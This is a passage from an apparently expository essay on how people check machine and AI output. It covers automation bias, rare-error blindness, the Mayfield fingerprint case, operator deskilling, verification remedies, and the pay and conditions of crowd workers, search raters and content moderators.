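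Results varied greatly between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any one system. Comparing the combination with the better of the person and the machine also assumes that somebody knows beforehand which is better. Most of the experiments involved choosing from a fixed set of options. In the few where people created something, such as a text or a picture, the combination did slightly better than either alone, though the gain could be due to chance.

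Later work has mostly supported the main finding. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) used AI agents to find and combine newer studies, almost none of which were in the original set. Human-AI combinations again did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone. But *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall loss or gain in the experiments published in 2022 and 2023, so the size of the loss may depend on which systems and tasks researchers study.

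### What the successes had in common

Experts did best when they had information the machine lacked, such as what San Francisco's forecasters saw on their satellite films or what a sales planner knew about a coming promotion. But clinicians who interviewed their subjects also had information the formula lacked, and they did worse than it did. They probably gave their impressions too much weight, and they rarely found out what happened to the people they had assessed.

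Forecasters get that feedback within days. Snellman's weekly scores also showed them whether their changes had improved on the machine. Novak and colleagues observe that the national forecasters nearly doubled their lead over the European model in five years. They think a greater emphasis on starting from the best guidance, and changing it only when confidence was high, helped. They worked at the forecasting center and base this on their own experience, not on an experiment. For *Forecaster perspectives on model quality and verification at the Norwegian Meteorological Institute* (2026), Remes, Køltzow and colleagues asked 50 forecasters what they needed, and one request was for records of how models had performed in similar past situations.

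Most laboratory experiments give people little chance to learn in this way. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) found that only ten of the studies in Vaccaro's collection told participants how they had done, and only three of those reported how results changed from trial to trial. The paper's reanalysis of three published datasets detected learning, and the human–AI combinations looked less disappointing once that learning was taken into account.

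Experts also did better when they left most of the machine's answers alone. Take the reviewer from the start of this section and the machine that makes four errors in 1,000 answers. If she checks all 1,000, the number of errors rises from four to about 21. Suppose instead that some signal, such as the machine's low confidence or a fact that only she knows, picks out 20 answers that include three of the four errors. If she checks only those, she fixes about two errors and probably spoils no correct answers, so about two errors remain. If she checks 20 answers at random, they will probably include none of the errors, and on average she will do slightly more harm than good.

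## Why did reviewers miss machine errors?

The calculation in the last section was based on a reviewer who catches 70% of a machine's errors, however many it makes. Real reviewers are less consistent. They may follow the machine's advice even when the evidence in front of them contradicts it, or miss errors because errors are rare. A ranked list or a colleague's opinion can shape what they expect to find, and they may get worse at a task when a machine does most of it.

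### An aid that was usually right

*Automation bias* can make people follow a machine's wrong advice or miss a problem that it did not flag. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick looked for both mistakes in a simulated flight task in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Skitka's report to NASA, in *Automation*, gives fuller figures for what appears to be the same experiment.

Eighty students each spent just over an hour using a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target. They also had to watch four gauges and a map, and press a button at each of 100 events, when a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. Half the students had a computer aid that announced events and told them which button to press. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right. The aid gave the right instruction for 88 events, a wrong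 one for six, and none for the other six.

| What the aid did | Events | Average correct responses with the aid | Average correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Gave no prompt | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | About 6 (from the totals) |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, even though the correct answer was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six wrong instructions.

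Over all 100 events in the 1999 study, students with the aid gave five more correct responses on average than students without it. The aid alerted them to many events that unaided students missed. The paper's abstract says that students without the aid did better, which is true of the 12 events where the aid failed but not of all 100. If the aided students had kept responding in the same way, the aid would have had to fail at about one event in five to cancel its benefit.

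The students guessed, on average, that the aid announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. But those who felt it had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds.

Students in a laboratory have little at stake, so trained professionals may behave differently. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment that Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Beside each image they saw a rating that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made it up. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

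| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Correct suggestions probably improved the figures in the middle column, so wrong suggestions probably account for only part of the gap. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) has a better comparison, because its nine readers judged the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked a nonexistent aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but only seven of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 either way. Experience helped in both studies, but Dratsch's very experienced radiologists still got most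 of the wrongly labelled images wrong.

### When errors are rare

The radiologists in Dratsch's study saw a wrong suggestion in about one image in four. Many reviewers see hundreds of correct answers before a wrong one, and this rarity makes errors harder to notice even when the machine gives no advice.

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) notes that trained radiologists and airport security officers are also more likely to miss rare targets.

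One explanation is habit. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, people who nearly always answer "nothing there" may begin to give that answer before they have looked properly. But Wolfe's group found that making people respond more slowly did not help, so haste is probably not the whole explanation. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) compared 60 people's searches for common and rare targets and attributed most of the missed rare targets to wandering attention.

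Because of this effect, reviewers miss a larger share of a machine's errors as the machine improves. Suppose a reviewer checks 10,000 answers and misses errors at the rates Wolfe's group found. If the machine is wrong half the time, it makes 5,000 errors, and she misses 350. If it is wrong once in 100 answers, it makes 100 errors, and she misses 30. A 50-fold drop in the machine's errors therefore produces only about a 12-fold drop in the errors that remain after her review.

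The better machine is still well worth having, but a manager who assumed that the reviewer would still miss only 7% of errors would expect seven to get through, not 30. The real number could be higher than 30 if the remaining errors are also less obvious, as they are in machine translation. Wolfe's participants looked for the same kind of target at both rates, so the estimate of 30 doesn't account for errors becoming harder to spot.

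### The fingerprint on the detonator bag

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and asked for help identifying it. The FBI's computer searched millions of prints and returned the 20 most similar. An FBI examiner compared them with the Madrid print and decided it belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. A second examiner verified the match, and a unit chief reviewed it and agreed.

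On 13 April the FBI learned that the Spanish laboratory had compared the prints and got a negative result. The FBI still arrested Mayfield on 6 May. On 19 May an independent expert appointed by the court agreed with the FBI's match, and that same day the Spanish police announced that the print belonged to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud. Mayfield went home the next day, after two weeks in custody.

The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General investigated how four experts had made the same mistake. Daoud's prints were not in the FBI's database, but the search had found someone else with an unusually similar print. Up to ten of the points where ridges ended or split were arranged in nearly the same way in both prints.

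A large database makes such coincidences more likely. Suppose one print in ten million resembles the Madrid print this closely by chance. An examiner who compares the Madrid print with a single suspect's prints will almost never be misled, but a search of 40 million prints will find about four lookalikes, and a good search program will put them at the top of the list.

The similarity misled the examiners partly because they reasoned backwards from it. Once they had found the matching points, they began to see other features of Mayfield's clear print in blurred parts of the Madrid one. The upper left of the Madrid print did not match his at all. They explained this as a separate touch, perhaps by another person, although the ridges ran consistently across the gap and the pressure was the same on both sides. Under FBI rules, a single unexplained difference was enough to rule out a match, but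 the examiners had a plausible explanation for every difference. The Inspector General thought there were too many such explanations for the identification to be certain.

The second examiner knew that a colleague had already declared a match. Some members of an international panel that the FBI convened said this had "tainted" the verification, but the Inspector General did not find compelling evidence for that. The second examiner had retired and declined to be interviewed, and FBI rules had not required him to record how he reached his conclusion. The court's expert made the same mistake, although he had no colleague at the FBI to contradict.

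His agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the court had appointed him to review the FBI's identification and he too knew what answer the FBI had reached. It does suggest that an examiner could make the error without feeling loyalty to a colleague. All four experts were looking at the same misleading pair of prints, and a shared cause of error can mislead any number of checkers, as the badly written 1 on the punched-card form did.

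The Inspector General also rejected the suggestion that the examiners had too much faith in the computer. The first examiner had searched at least seven other prints from the Madrid case without declaring a match. The laboratory trusted its own examiners too much. It repeated that it was "absolutely confident" two days after learning of the Spanish result, before finding out the reasons for it, and did not ask a fresh examiner to look at the print. By then it also knew that Mayfield was a Muslim who had represented a convicted terrorist. One examiner admitted that the laboratory might have been more sceptical about a match with somebody like the "Maytag Repairman", an ordinary man from a television advertisement.

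### Moving the true match

The psychologist Itiel Dror tested whether fingerprint experts' decisions depended on what they expected. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias and the Big Fingerprint Dust-Up*, he gave five experts prints that they had matched in their own old cases, without telling them so and with different information about the case. Most of them changed their minds, but five people are too few to show how common such reversals are.

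A much larger experiment tested whether a computer's list creates expectations too. Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, sent 23 working examiners lists of candidates for 160 crime-scene prints of low or medium quality. The examiners thought the prints were part of their normal casework. Each list had 10 or 20 candidates, and the examiners had to decide on every one, making 55,200 comparisons in all. Some lists did not contain the true match. In the others, the researchers put it first, near the top, near the bottom or last.

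The true match's position in the list had little effect overall on how often examiners failed to identify it. They failed 26.2% of the time when it was first, 28.3% when it was near the top, 31.3% when it was near the bottom and 26.3% when it was last. These differences could be due to chance. But examiners spent longer on the true match when it was first, and when they worked quickly, they were more likely to miss a true match lower down the list.

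The examiners also declared 49 false matches, mostly with the first or second candidate. In 37 of these, they had marked more than one match on the same list, which they knew was impossible, so they had probably clicked the wrong button. Most of the other 12 also involved candidates near the top of the list.

Examiners may have chosen these candidates because they looked most like the crime-scene print, not because of their position on the list. Dror and Wertheim reply that examiners sometimes chose a wrong candidate even when the true match was further down. This does not fully rule out resemblance as the explanation, since an examiner can mistake a close lookalike for a match whatever else is on the list. Their second experiment is better evidence because it put the candidates on some lists in random order. The 31 false matches were again mostly near the top, and on lists of ten they were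 more common when the order was random.

Randomising the order also made examiners more likely to miss the true match, although a third experiment did not find this. The examiners did not know that the order had changed, so they may have relied on a ranking that no longer meant anything. A laboratory that told its examiners the lists were shuffled might get different results.

### Bainbridge's ironies

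Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was concerned with what happens to people's abilities over years of working beside a machine. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote mainly about chemical plants and similar industries, where an automatic system runs the process and a human operator watches it. Her argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Designers regard the operator as unreliable and automate as much of her work as they can. She is left with whatever they could not automate, however badly the remaining tasks fit together.
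2. Her main jobs are now to watch the system and to take over if it fails.
3. Taking over requires practised skill, and skill fades without use. An operator who used to keep the process steady may now overcorrect and make it swing back and forth.
4. She also needs to know what state the process is in. Operators who ran plants by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. An operator who suddenly has to take over gets no such time.
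5. She will have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, so she needs more skill than an operator who runs the process every day, not less.
6. Watching is no easier. Even a highly motivated person cannot pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. An alarm can watch for her, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails.
7. If the designers chose a computer because it makes better decisions than she does, she is in no position to judge whether each decision is right.

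Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which seldom need human intervention, may require the most spending on operator training. She also warned that early systems might look safer than they were. The people watching them had once run the process by hand, and their successors would not have that experience.

Making operators write down readings every hour would not keep them alert, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short time each shift or, where that was too dangerous, practice on a simulator. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that keeps compensating for a growing fault can hide it until it is too late to correct.

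Some of these steps rest on experiments, such as those on attention, but the paper did not measure how much skill operators lost or how quickly. The speed matters because plant managers can plan much more easily for a skill that fades over ten years than for one that fades in a few months.

### Endoscopists with the AI switched off

A study of colonoscopy suggests that the decline can be quick. In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors' performance is usually measured by the share of examinations in which they find at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites 20 randomised trials in which AI that marks possible growths on the screen raised this share by about eight percentage points.

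Four Polish centres introduced such a program in late 2021 and switched it on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The same 19 doctors did the examinations in both periods, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies before the study.

| Unaided examinations | Before AI | After AI |
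|---|---|---|
| Number | 795 | 648 |
| With at least one adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Adenomas per examination | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas per examination | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Patients' median age | 62 | 59 |
| Male patients | 38.0% | 45.4% |

The detection rate fell by six points, with a plausible range of about 1.6 to 10.5 points. For advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, the doctors found as many as before, but there were too few to rule out a change.

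The main weakness is that the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without the program. They also had no comparison group of centres that never had it, so anything else that changed that winter could have lowered the rate. The later patients were slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas, but more of the later patients were men, who have more. The fall remained after adjusting for age and sex, but the researchers did not know why 37% of the patients had come for an examination, and the reason could affect how many had adenomas.

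Even if the program caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They had been practising for nearly 28 years on average and were unlikely to forget how to recognise an adenoma in three months. They also still did almost half of their examinations unaided, far more practice than Bainbridge's short daily session. More likely, they had got used to waiting for the program's marks and looked less carefully when it was off. The researchers made a similar suggestion to Scientific American, saying that regular users may become less motivated and focused when they work without AI.

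The distinction matters for choosing a remedy, because more practice will not help a doctor who can see the growth but has stopped looking hard. It also matters for interpreting trials of the program. If using the program makes doctors less careful when it is off, a trial that compares the same doctors' aided and unaided examinations will exaggerate how much it helps.

### Which remedies worked?

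Skitka tested three remedies in a second flight experiment with 144 students, all of whom had the computer aid. Some worked alone and others in pairs. Some saw the word "Verify" beside each instruction. In training, students learned either that they could check the aid's instructions, that they must check them, or that people tend to rely on such aids too much and make two typical kinds of error.

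Only the explanation of automation bias helped students reject wrong instructions. Those who received it followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, a third fewer than the 3.84 among students with ordinary training. The explanation takes little time because people need to hear it only once. But it didn't help students notice events that the aid failed to announce, and they missed about 1.85 of six regardless of training. Neither a partner nor the "Verify" message affected either kind of error.

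The partner's failure to help is understandable, because both students watched the same screen with the same wrong instructions, and the second also had a list of multiplication problems to do. They were much less independent than the punched-card operators, who each did the same work separately.

In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied airline pilots in simulated flights. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automatic systems more often and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may have made them more careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. The pilots also tended to "remember" seeing expected readings that had not been there, so a reviewer's honest claim that she checked something is not good evidence that she did.

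*Seeded errors* are mistakes that a manager adds on purpose to keep reviewers alert. The evidence that they work is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, including having two people search together. Only short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right raised detection, and these also caused more false alarms. In a simulated breast-screening task, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding test images with known targets did not improve detection over having two people screen every image.

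The more common the errors need to be, the more work seeding them adds. Suppose a machine makes 10 errors in 1,000 answers. To raise the share of errors to 10%, a manager has to add 100 wrong answers, which gives the reviewer 10% more work. Raising it to half takes 980 wrong answers, which nearly doubles the work. Somebody must also remove any seeded errors the reviewer misses before they reach a customer. Bainbridge advised against making the machine itself fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. Even if seeded errors don't make reviewers more alert, they are useful for measuring what share of errors a reviewer misses.

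Another possible remedy is to have reviewers make their own judgment before they see the machine's answer. Experiments on fingerprint examiners give some indirect support for this. In *Cognitive and Contextual Influences in Determination of Latent Fingerprint Suitability*, Fraser-Mackenzie, Dror and Wertheim found that examiners were more likely to judge a crime-scene print good enough to use when they saw it beside a non-matching print from another person than when they saw it alone. After the Mayfield case, the Office of the Inspector General recommended that FBI examiners record the features of a crime-scene print before looking at any candidate print, which would make it harder to reason backwards from the candidate.

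But judging first does not guarantee a better result. Radiologists were supposed to judge first when they used the early mammogram software, which still brought no benefit. Judging first also uses up most of the time the machine could have saved, because the reviewer has to do a full reading and then compare the two answers. Recording a print's features adds less work, because the examiner has to study them anyway.

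*Explanations* of the machine's answer seem to help least. They made no significant difference on average in the experiments Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed. They also take time to read, and a plausible one may reassure a reviewer about a wrong answer, as the examiners' own explanations reassured them about Mayfield's print. There is still a good argument for explanations. Bainbridge thought that if a person has to check a computer's decisions, the computer should make them by a method and at a speed the person can follow, even if another method is more efficient. Otherwise the reviewer cannot tell at which step they disagree.

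The Office of the Inspector General also recommended *blind verification*, in which the second examiner does not know what the first one decided. But if a laboratory sends only its matches for verification, the second examiner can still guess that the first one found a match. To prevent this, the laboratory has to mix in pairs that the first examiner rejected. With one rejected pair for every match, the second examiner has twice as many comparisons to make. Even then, two examiners working separately can mistake the same lookalike for a match, so a laboratory that searches a huge database also needs a stricter standard for what counts as a match.

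## Who did this work, and on what terms?

Blind verification, daily practice and time to study the evidence all cost money. Employers and customers usually decided how much to spend on these, rather than the people who checked the machines' output. The work they offered ranged from a government job with a pension to an unpaid ten-second puzzle.

### When somebody rejected an answer

| Arrangement | Who set the rules | Who measured quality | Who bore the cost of a rejected answer | How a worker could contest it |
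|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried clerks, such as postal keyers | The employer | The employer, with regular speed and accuracy tests | The employer, which paid by the hour | Through a union |
| Outsourced raters, such as Google's | The client | The client and its contractor | The employer at first, but low scores could cut a rater's hours | By complaining to the contractor, which had not written the rules |
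| Crowd workers on Mechanical Turk | Each requester | The same requester | The worker | By writing to the requester, who could ignore her |
| Website visitors who solved reCAPTCHA | The developers | A program, using words with known answers | The visitor, who had to try again | Not at all |
| Volunteers, such as Reddit's moderators | Mostly the volunteers, within the company's rules | Other volunteers and users | The volunteer, in wasted time | By arguing, quitting or protesting |

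A postal keyer who mistyped an address still got her hourly wage. On Mechanical Turk, a requester could reject a finished task without giving a reason, keep the answer and pay nothing. The rejection also lowered the worker's *approval rate*, the share of her submitted work that requesters had accepted. Many requesters offered tasks only to people with a high approval rate, so a rejection by one requester could make her ineligible for other requesters' tasks.

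### An hour on Mechanical Turk

Amazon showed workers the price of each task but not how long it would take. Hara, Adams and colleagues (2017), in *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, used records from a browser add-on that estimated hourly pay. The records covered 3.8 million tasks, mostly from 2015 and 2016, by 2,676 workers who had chosen to install the add-on. The typical worker earned about $2 an hour, and only 4% earned more than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25.

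The exact figure depends on what counts as working time.

| What counts as work | Median hourly pay per worker | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Each task from acceptance to submission, with overlaps counted more than once | $1.77 | $3.13 |
| The same, with overlaps counted once | $2.11 | $3.48 |
| The same, plus gaps of up to a minute between tasks | $1.99 | $3.32 |

The first method understates pay, because workers often accepted several tasks at once to stop other people from taking them. The third counts some of the unpaid time workers spent looking for their next task or waiting for pages to load, which lowers the median by about 6%. The paper's introduction gives a much larger effect, with the median rising from $1.77 to $3.18 if unpaid work is ignored, but the two figures are not comparable because the first is for a typical worker and the second for a typical stretch of work. Unpaid searching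 could still lower the median by more than 6%, because the third method leaves out any search that took over a minute.

Workers seem to have lost more to tasks they didn't finish. They gave up on about 13% of the tasks they accepted, perhaps because the instructions made no sense or the page didn't work, and these abandoned tasks account for almost a third of the recorded hours. Some of that time was probably not spent working, since the median abandoned task lasted 28 seconds but the average was over six minutes, so a few must have stayed open for a very long time. Requesters rejected only 0.6% of the tasks whose outcome was known. Workers may have kept this figure low by giving up on tasks they feared requesters would reject.

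The average requester paid $11.58 an hour, but requesters who paid less posted far more tasks. Median pay was $10.30 an hour for evaluating videos and $1.24 an hour for transcribing data.

The $2 figure has limits because the people who installed the add-on may not have been typical, and half of them had no more than about six hours of recorded work. Hara and colleagues also did not know where these workers lived, which matters because $2 buys much more in India than in Ohio.

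### Workers rate the requesters

Amazon showed requesters each worker's approval rate but gave workers no similar information about requesters. In 2009 Lilly Irani and Six Silberman started Turkopticon, a website and browser add-on that let workers looking at a task see how other workers had scored the requester for communication, generosity, fairness and prompt payment. Their paper *Turkopticon* describes the tool as an activist project and argues that services like Mechanical Turk depend on keeping workers invisible.

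Turkopticon reviews seem to have been informative. In a study published in 2020, Alan Benson, Aaron Sojourner and Akhmed Umyarov did tasks for requesters with good and bad scores. Those with good scores paid about 40% more per hour, because their tasks took less time and they rejected less work. The researchers also posted tasks under different reputations. A good reputation attracted workers faster, with no loss of work quality, so decent requesters could benefit from the system too.

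Turkopticon could not force employers to pay. One of its developers told IG Metall, a German trade union, that most of the employers they had talked to accepted the need for such a system, though some workers had abused it. He did not know Amazon's opinion, but the company had bought the domain name turkopticon.com. The project later moved from software towards organising workers. Its first lead organiser from among the workers was Sherry Stanley, a Mechanical Turk worker in West Virginia, according to Irani's *Turkopticon*, a history of the project's first 15 years.

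### Fifteen years of Google's raters

Google's search raters were paid by the hour and followed Google's rulebook, but contractors employed them. Search Engine Roundtable's *Who Are Google Quality Raters?* (2011) reports that they had to rate 30 results an hour. The figures below come from trade and general news reports and from raters themselves, not from payroll records.

| Year | Contractor | Hourly pay | Weekly hours |
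|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Leapforce and two others | $12 to $15 | 10 to 20 |
| 2017 | Leapforce | $13.50, or up to $17.40 for the best scorers | Up to 40, then about half |
| 2023 | Appen | $14 to $14.50 | At most 29 |
| 2025 | GlobalLogic | From $16, or from $21 for "super raters" | Not given |

US consumer prices rose by about a third between 2017 and 2025, so Leapforce's 2017 wage of $13.50 was worth about $18 in 2025 dollars. GlobalLogic's starting wage of $16 was therefore lower in real terms, even though its staff mostly did the harder work of rating chatbot answers and AI summaries.

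Raters' income depended on their hours as well as their hourly rate. Search Engine Roundtable (2017) reports that thousands of Leapforce's raters learned by email in April 2017 that their hours would be halved. A rater working 40 hours a week at $13.50 an hour would have gone from $540 a week to $270. Contractors could also cut an individual rater's hours for low scores. According to an Ars Technica investigation quoted in Boing Boing's *Google order its secretive "raters'" hours cut, so now they're going public* (2017), some tasks were hidden tests for which Google had already decided the answers. Raters whose answers differed too much from Google's could work only one hour a day until their scores improved. Raters also took weekly quizzes to keep up with rule changes, and said these were unpaid and could take several hours.

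In 2019 Google said its suppliers would have to pay at least $15 an hour. It had just dropped that requirement when a rater wrote in a commentary for Fortune (2024) that he still earned $14, the same as when he started almost two years earlier, and that new raters were getting $12 or even $10. Google replied that it had never employed its suppliers' staff, and that most suppliers were in states with a minimum wage of at least $15.

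Fortune (2025) reports a complaint that GlobalLogic restricted the use of its online social spaces after Ricardo Levario, who led a team of raters, circulated a union survey about pay. That August, GlobalLogic laid off more than 200 people who worked on Google's AI products. According to IANS's *Google lays off over 200 AI contractors*, Google said that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors were responsible for working conditions. Raters could therefore take complaints about rules or deadlines either to a contractor that had to satisfy Google or to Google itself, which said they were not its employees.

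Better-paid work could still be insecure. *Uber & Google AI training contractors tell of long hours* (Bitter, 2026) describes four contractors at Uber's AI training business, three of whom worked on Google projects. They said they earned more than they had in similar jobs, but complained of chaotic schedules and unexplained dismissals.

### Moderators' injuries

Most of Facebook's reviewers, usually called content moderators, also worked for contractors. Their job could involve watching footage of murders and child abuse. In September 2018 Selena Scola, who had moderated posts in California, sued Facebook, saying the work had given her post-traumatic stress disorder.

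In May 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle the case, which covered 11,250 current and former moderators in four US states. That is about $4,600 a person before legal fees. Each would get at least $1,000, and people with a diagnosed condition could claim more. Facebook also promised more counselling, and tools that muted videos and showed them in black and white. It admitted no wrongdoing, and no court ruled on whether the work had caused the injuries.

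Ruth Spence and colleagues surveyed 213 moderators and found that those who saw distressing material more often were more distressed, although distressed people may also remember more of what upset them. The research cannot establish how many moderators the work has harmed, since those who left because of it would not have been in the survey.

The longest legal dispute is in Kenya, where Meta used a contractor called Sama to moderate posts from across Africa. Daniel Motaung, a South African moderator, sued both companies in 2022. He said that working conditions were poor and that Sama had dismissed him for trying to form a union. About 185 other moderators lost their jobs when Meta changed contractors. They sued in 2023, alleging that the new contractor had blacklisted them.

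In 2023 a judge temporarily restored the moderators' jobs and ordered Meta to provide psychiatric care, as *Trauma Experienced by Staff at Nairobi Facebook Hub recognised in Legal Ruling* describes. Settlement talks failed that October. Late in 2024 the Guardian reported that a Nairobi psychiatrist had diagnosed PTSD in more than 140 of the moderators. They had joined a lawsuit and volunteered to be examined, so the share with PTSD among all of Sama's moderators could be much lower.

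Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it because it did not operate in the country and was not the direct employer. TRT World's *Meta can be sued over poor working conditions* reports that the Court of Appeal rejected this argument in September 2024 but refused to keep the dismissals suspended. In April 2026 the labour court ordered a Meta director to appear for cross-examination, according to Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives*. One of the moderators said at the time that they were receiving no mental health care, according to allAfrica's *Kenya*.

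The case was back in court on 19 October 2026, more than four years after Motaung first sued. Radio Generation's *184 former Facebook moderators take Meta labour dispute to court* (2026) reports that the court had still not established any of the claims, which include forced labour and human trafficking. Ngugi's *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (2026) reports that in November The Oversight Lab, a human rights group, called for compensation and tighter regulation of outsourcing.

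Reports of how much money the moderators want may mix up two cases. The Associated Press's *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026) puts the amount at $1.6 billion. But Conflict of Laws, a legal website, gives 1.6 billion as the size of a fund that plaintiffs in a separate Kenyan lawsuit want for victims of hateful posts.

By April 2026, Sama had stopped moderating posts for Meta but still labelled data for it. That month Meta ended a large contract with Sama, and Sama announced 1,108 layoffs.

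### Work without wages

Visitors who solved a reCAPTCHA were unpaid and had no choice of task, but a test with the extra word to transcribe took no longer than an ordinary one. In 2015 a woman who had solved a reCAPTCHA to open a Gmail account sued Google, which owned the service, for using her labour without pay. A federal judge dismissed the case the next year, partly because the plaintiff had not shown that she would have given up a free email account to avoid a few seconds of typing. The transcriptions were valuable to Google only because it collected so many.

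Reddit's volunteer moderators gave far more time. Hanlin Li, Brent Hecht and Stevie Chancellor used activity logs to estimate that moderators spent at least 466 hours a day on the work in 2020. At $20 an hour, a typical US rate for such work, that comes to $3.4 million a year. The true total is higher, since the logs do not record time spent reading a post and deciding to leave it alone.

These volunteers also had more say than many paid workers. They wrote most of their forums' rules and could refuse to enforce a rule they disliked. But Reddit owned the site, and when thousands of moderators closed their forums in June 2023 to protest new charges for outside software, the company warned that it could replace those who refused to reopen them.

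### Ghost work and heteromation

The anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri spent five years interviewing and surveying online workers in India and the United States. In their 2019 book, they called these workers' jobs *ghost work* because customers usually believe that software is doing them. They argued that automation will not eliminate these jobs, because each advance lets companies offer new services, which produce cases that software can't handle and people must. They called this the "paradox of automation's last mile".

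GlobalLogic's growth supports Gray and Suri's claim. A large language model can write answers that no earlier program could, and somebody then has to judge whether they are true. The company went from 25 super raters in 2023 to almost 2,000, according to Varsha Bansal's investigation for the Guardian, reprinted by Casilli (2025) in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*. The Postal Service is a counterexample, since its keying staff fell from about 32,000 to a little over 700. Gray and Suri could reply that their claim concerns all such work together, not one job. That is reasonable, but it makes the claim hard to test because few companies publish how many hours of human work their software needs.

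Hamid Ekbia and Bonnie Nardi are more concerned with who benefits. In 2014 they introduced the term *heteromation* for systems designed to rely on people for essential tasks rather than automate them. These people receive little or nothing while somebody else profits. The idea covers Mechanical Turk, social media and computer games in which players solve scientific puzzles. This range helps to explain how a few seconds of work from each of millions of people can add up to a valuable product. But it also puts a person who plays a game for fun in the same category as one who transcribes receipts to pay her rent, and only the second has much to lose if a requester rejects her work.

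Irani attributes the workers' invisibility to the way investors value software companies. Investors value these companies highly because they can serve many more customers without hiring many more people. A company that depends on human labour can be valued in the same way if that labour looks like part of the software. Mechanical Turk's design helps create this appearance because a program can send a question to a worker with a few lines of code, just as it would send one to another program. Silberman, Irani and Ross (2010) complained that engineers too often treated the workers as only that code. The arrangement also lets programmers think of themselves as inventors when they are in effect managing a workforce.

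SpinVox's refusal to say how many voicemails were transcribed by people fits Irani's argument. But some companies have become very valuable while openly selling human labelling. In June 2025, Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which was best known for selling such labelling. Irani's argument applies better to companies that sell finished software, because their customers expect it to work without human help.

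### What workers got out of it

Many people chose this work and had reasons to prefer it to other local jobs. Some of the raters who spoke to NPR (2023) valued working from home because health conditions or family duties kept them there. Hara and colleagues note that crowd work is open to people with disabilities who have trouble getting office jobs, although transcription, which may suit some of them, was the worst-paid kind. When John Horton surveyed Mechanical Turk workers around 2010, they rated online requesters as slightly fairer and more honest on average than ordinary employers in their own countries, though the difference could be due to chance.

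But applicants to an American call centre valued predictable hours more than working from home. Alexandre Mas and Amanda Pallais offered them a choice between jobs with different pay and conditions. On average, applicants would have given up 20% of their pay to avoid a schedule that the employer set at short notice, and 8% to work from home. By that measure, the raters whose hours Leapforce cut may have lost more than they gained from working at home.

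Companies also point to local wages. Moderators in Nairobi told Associated Press that they earned 60,000 shillings ($414) a month for watching horrific material eight hours a day. That is about $2.35 an hour. Sama said it paid four times the local minimum wage, which matches the moderators' figure, since the minimum for an unskilled labourer in Nairobi was then about 15,000 shillings. Whether the pay was good depends on the comparison. Sama needed people who knew several languages and could apply a complicated rulebook. They would normally expect more than an unskilled labourer, and they also risked PTSD, which the labourer did not. Sama said its workers had unlimited mental health support, and Meta said it required contractors to pay above the local industry standard and provide trained counsellors on site. The moderators dispute that the support was adequate.

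Pay for this work is sometimes low even by local standards. SOMO, a Dutch group that studies multinationals, cites a 2025 investigation that found people in the Philippines labelling data for Google's self-driving car business for less than the legal minimum wage.

### Did poor conditions make the answers worse?

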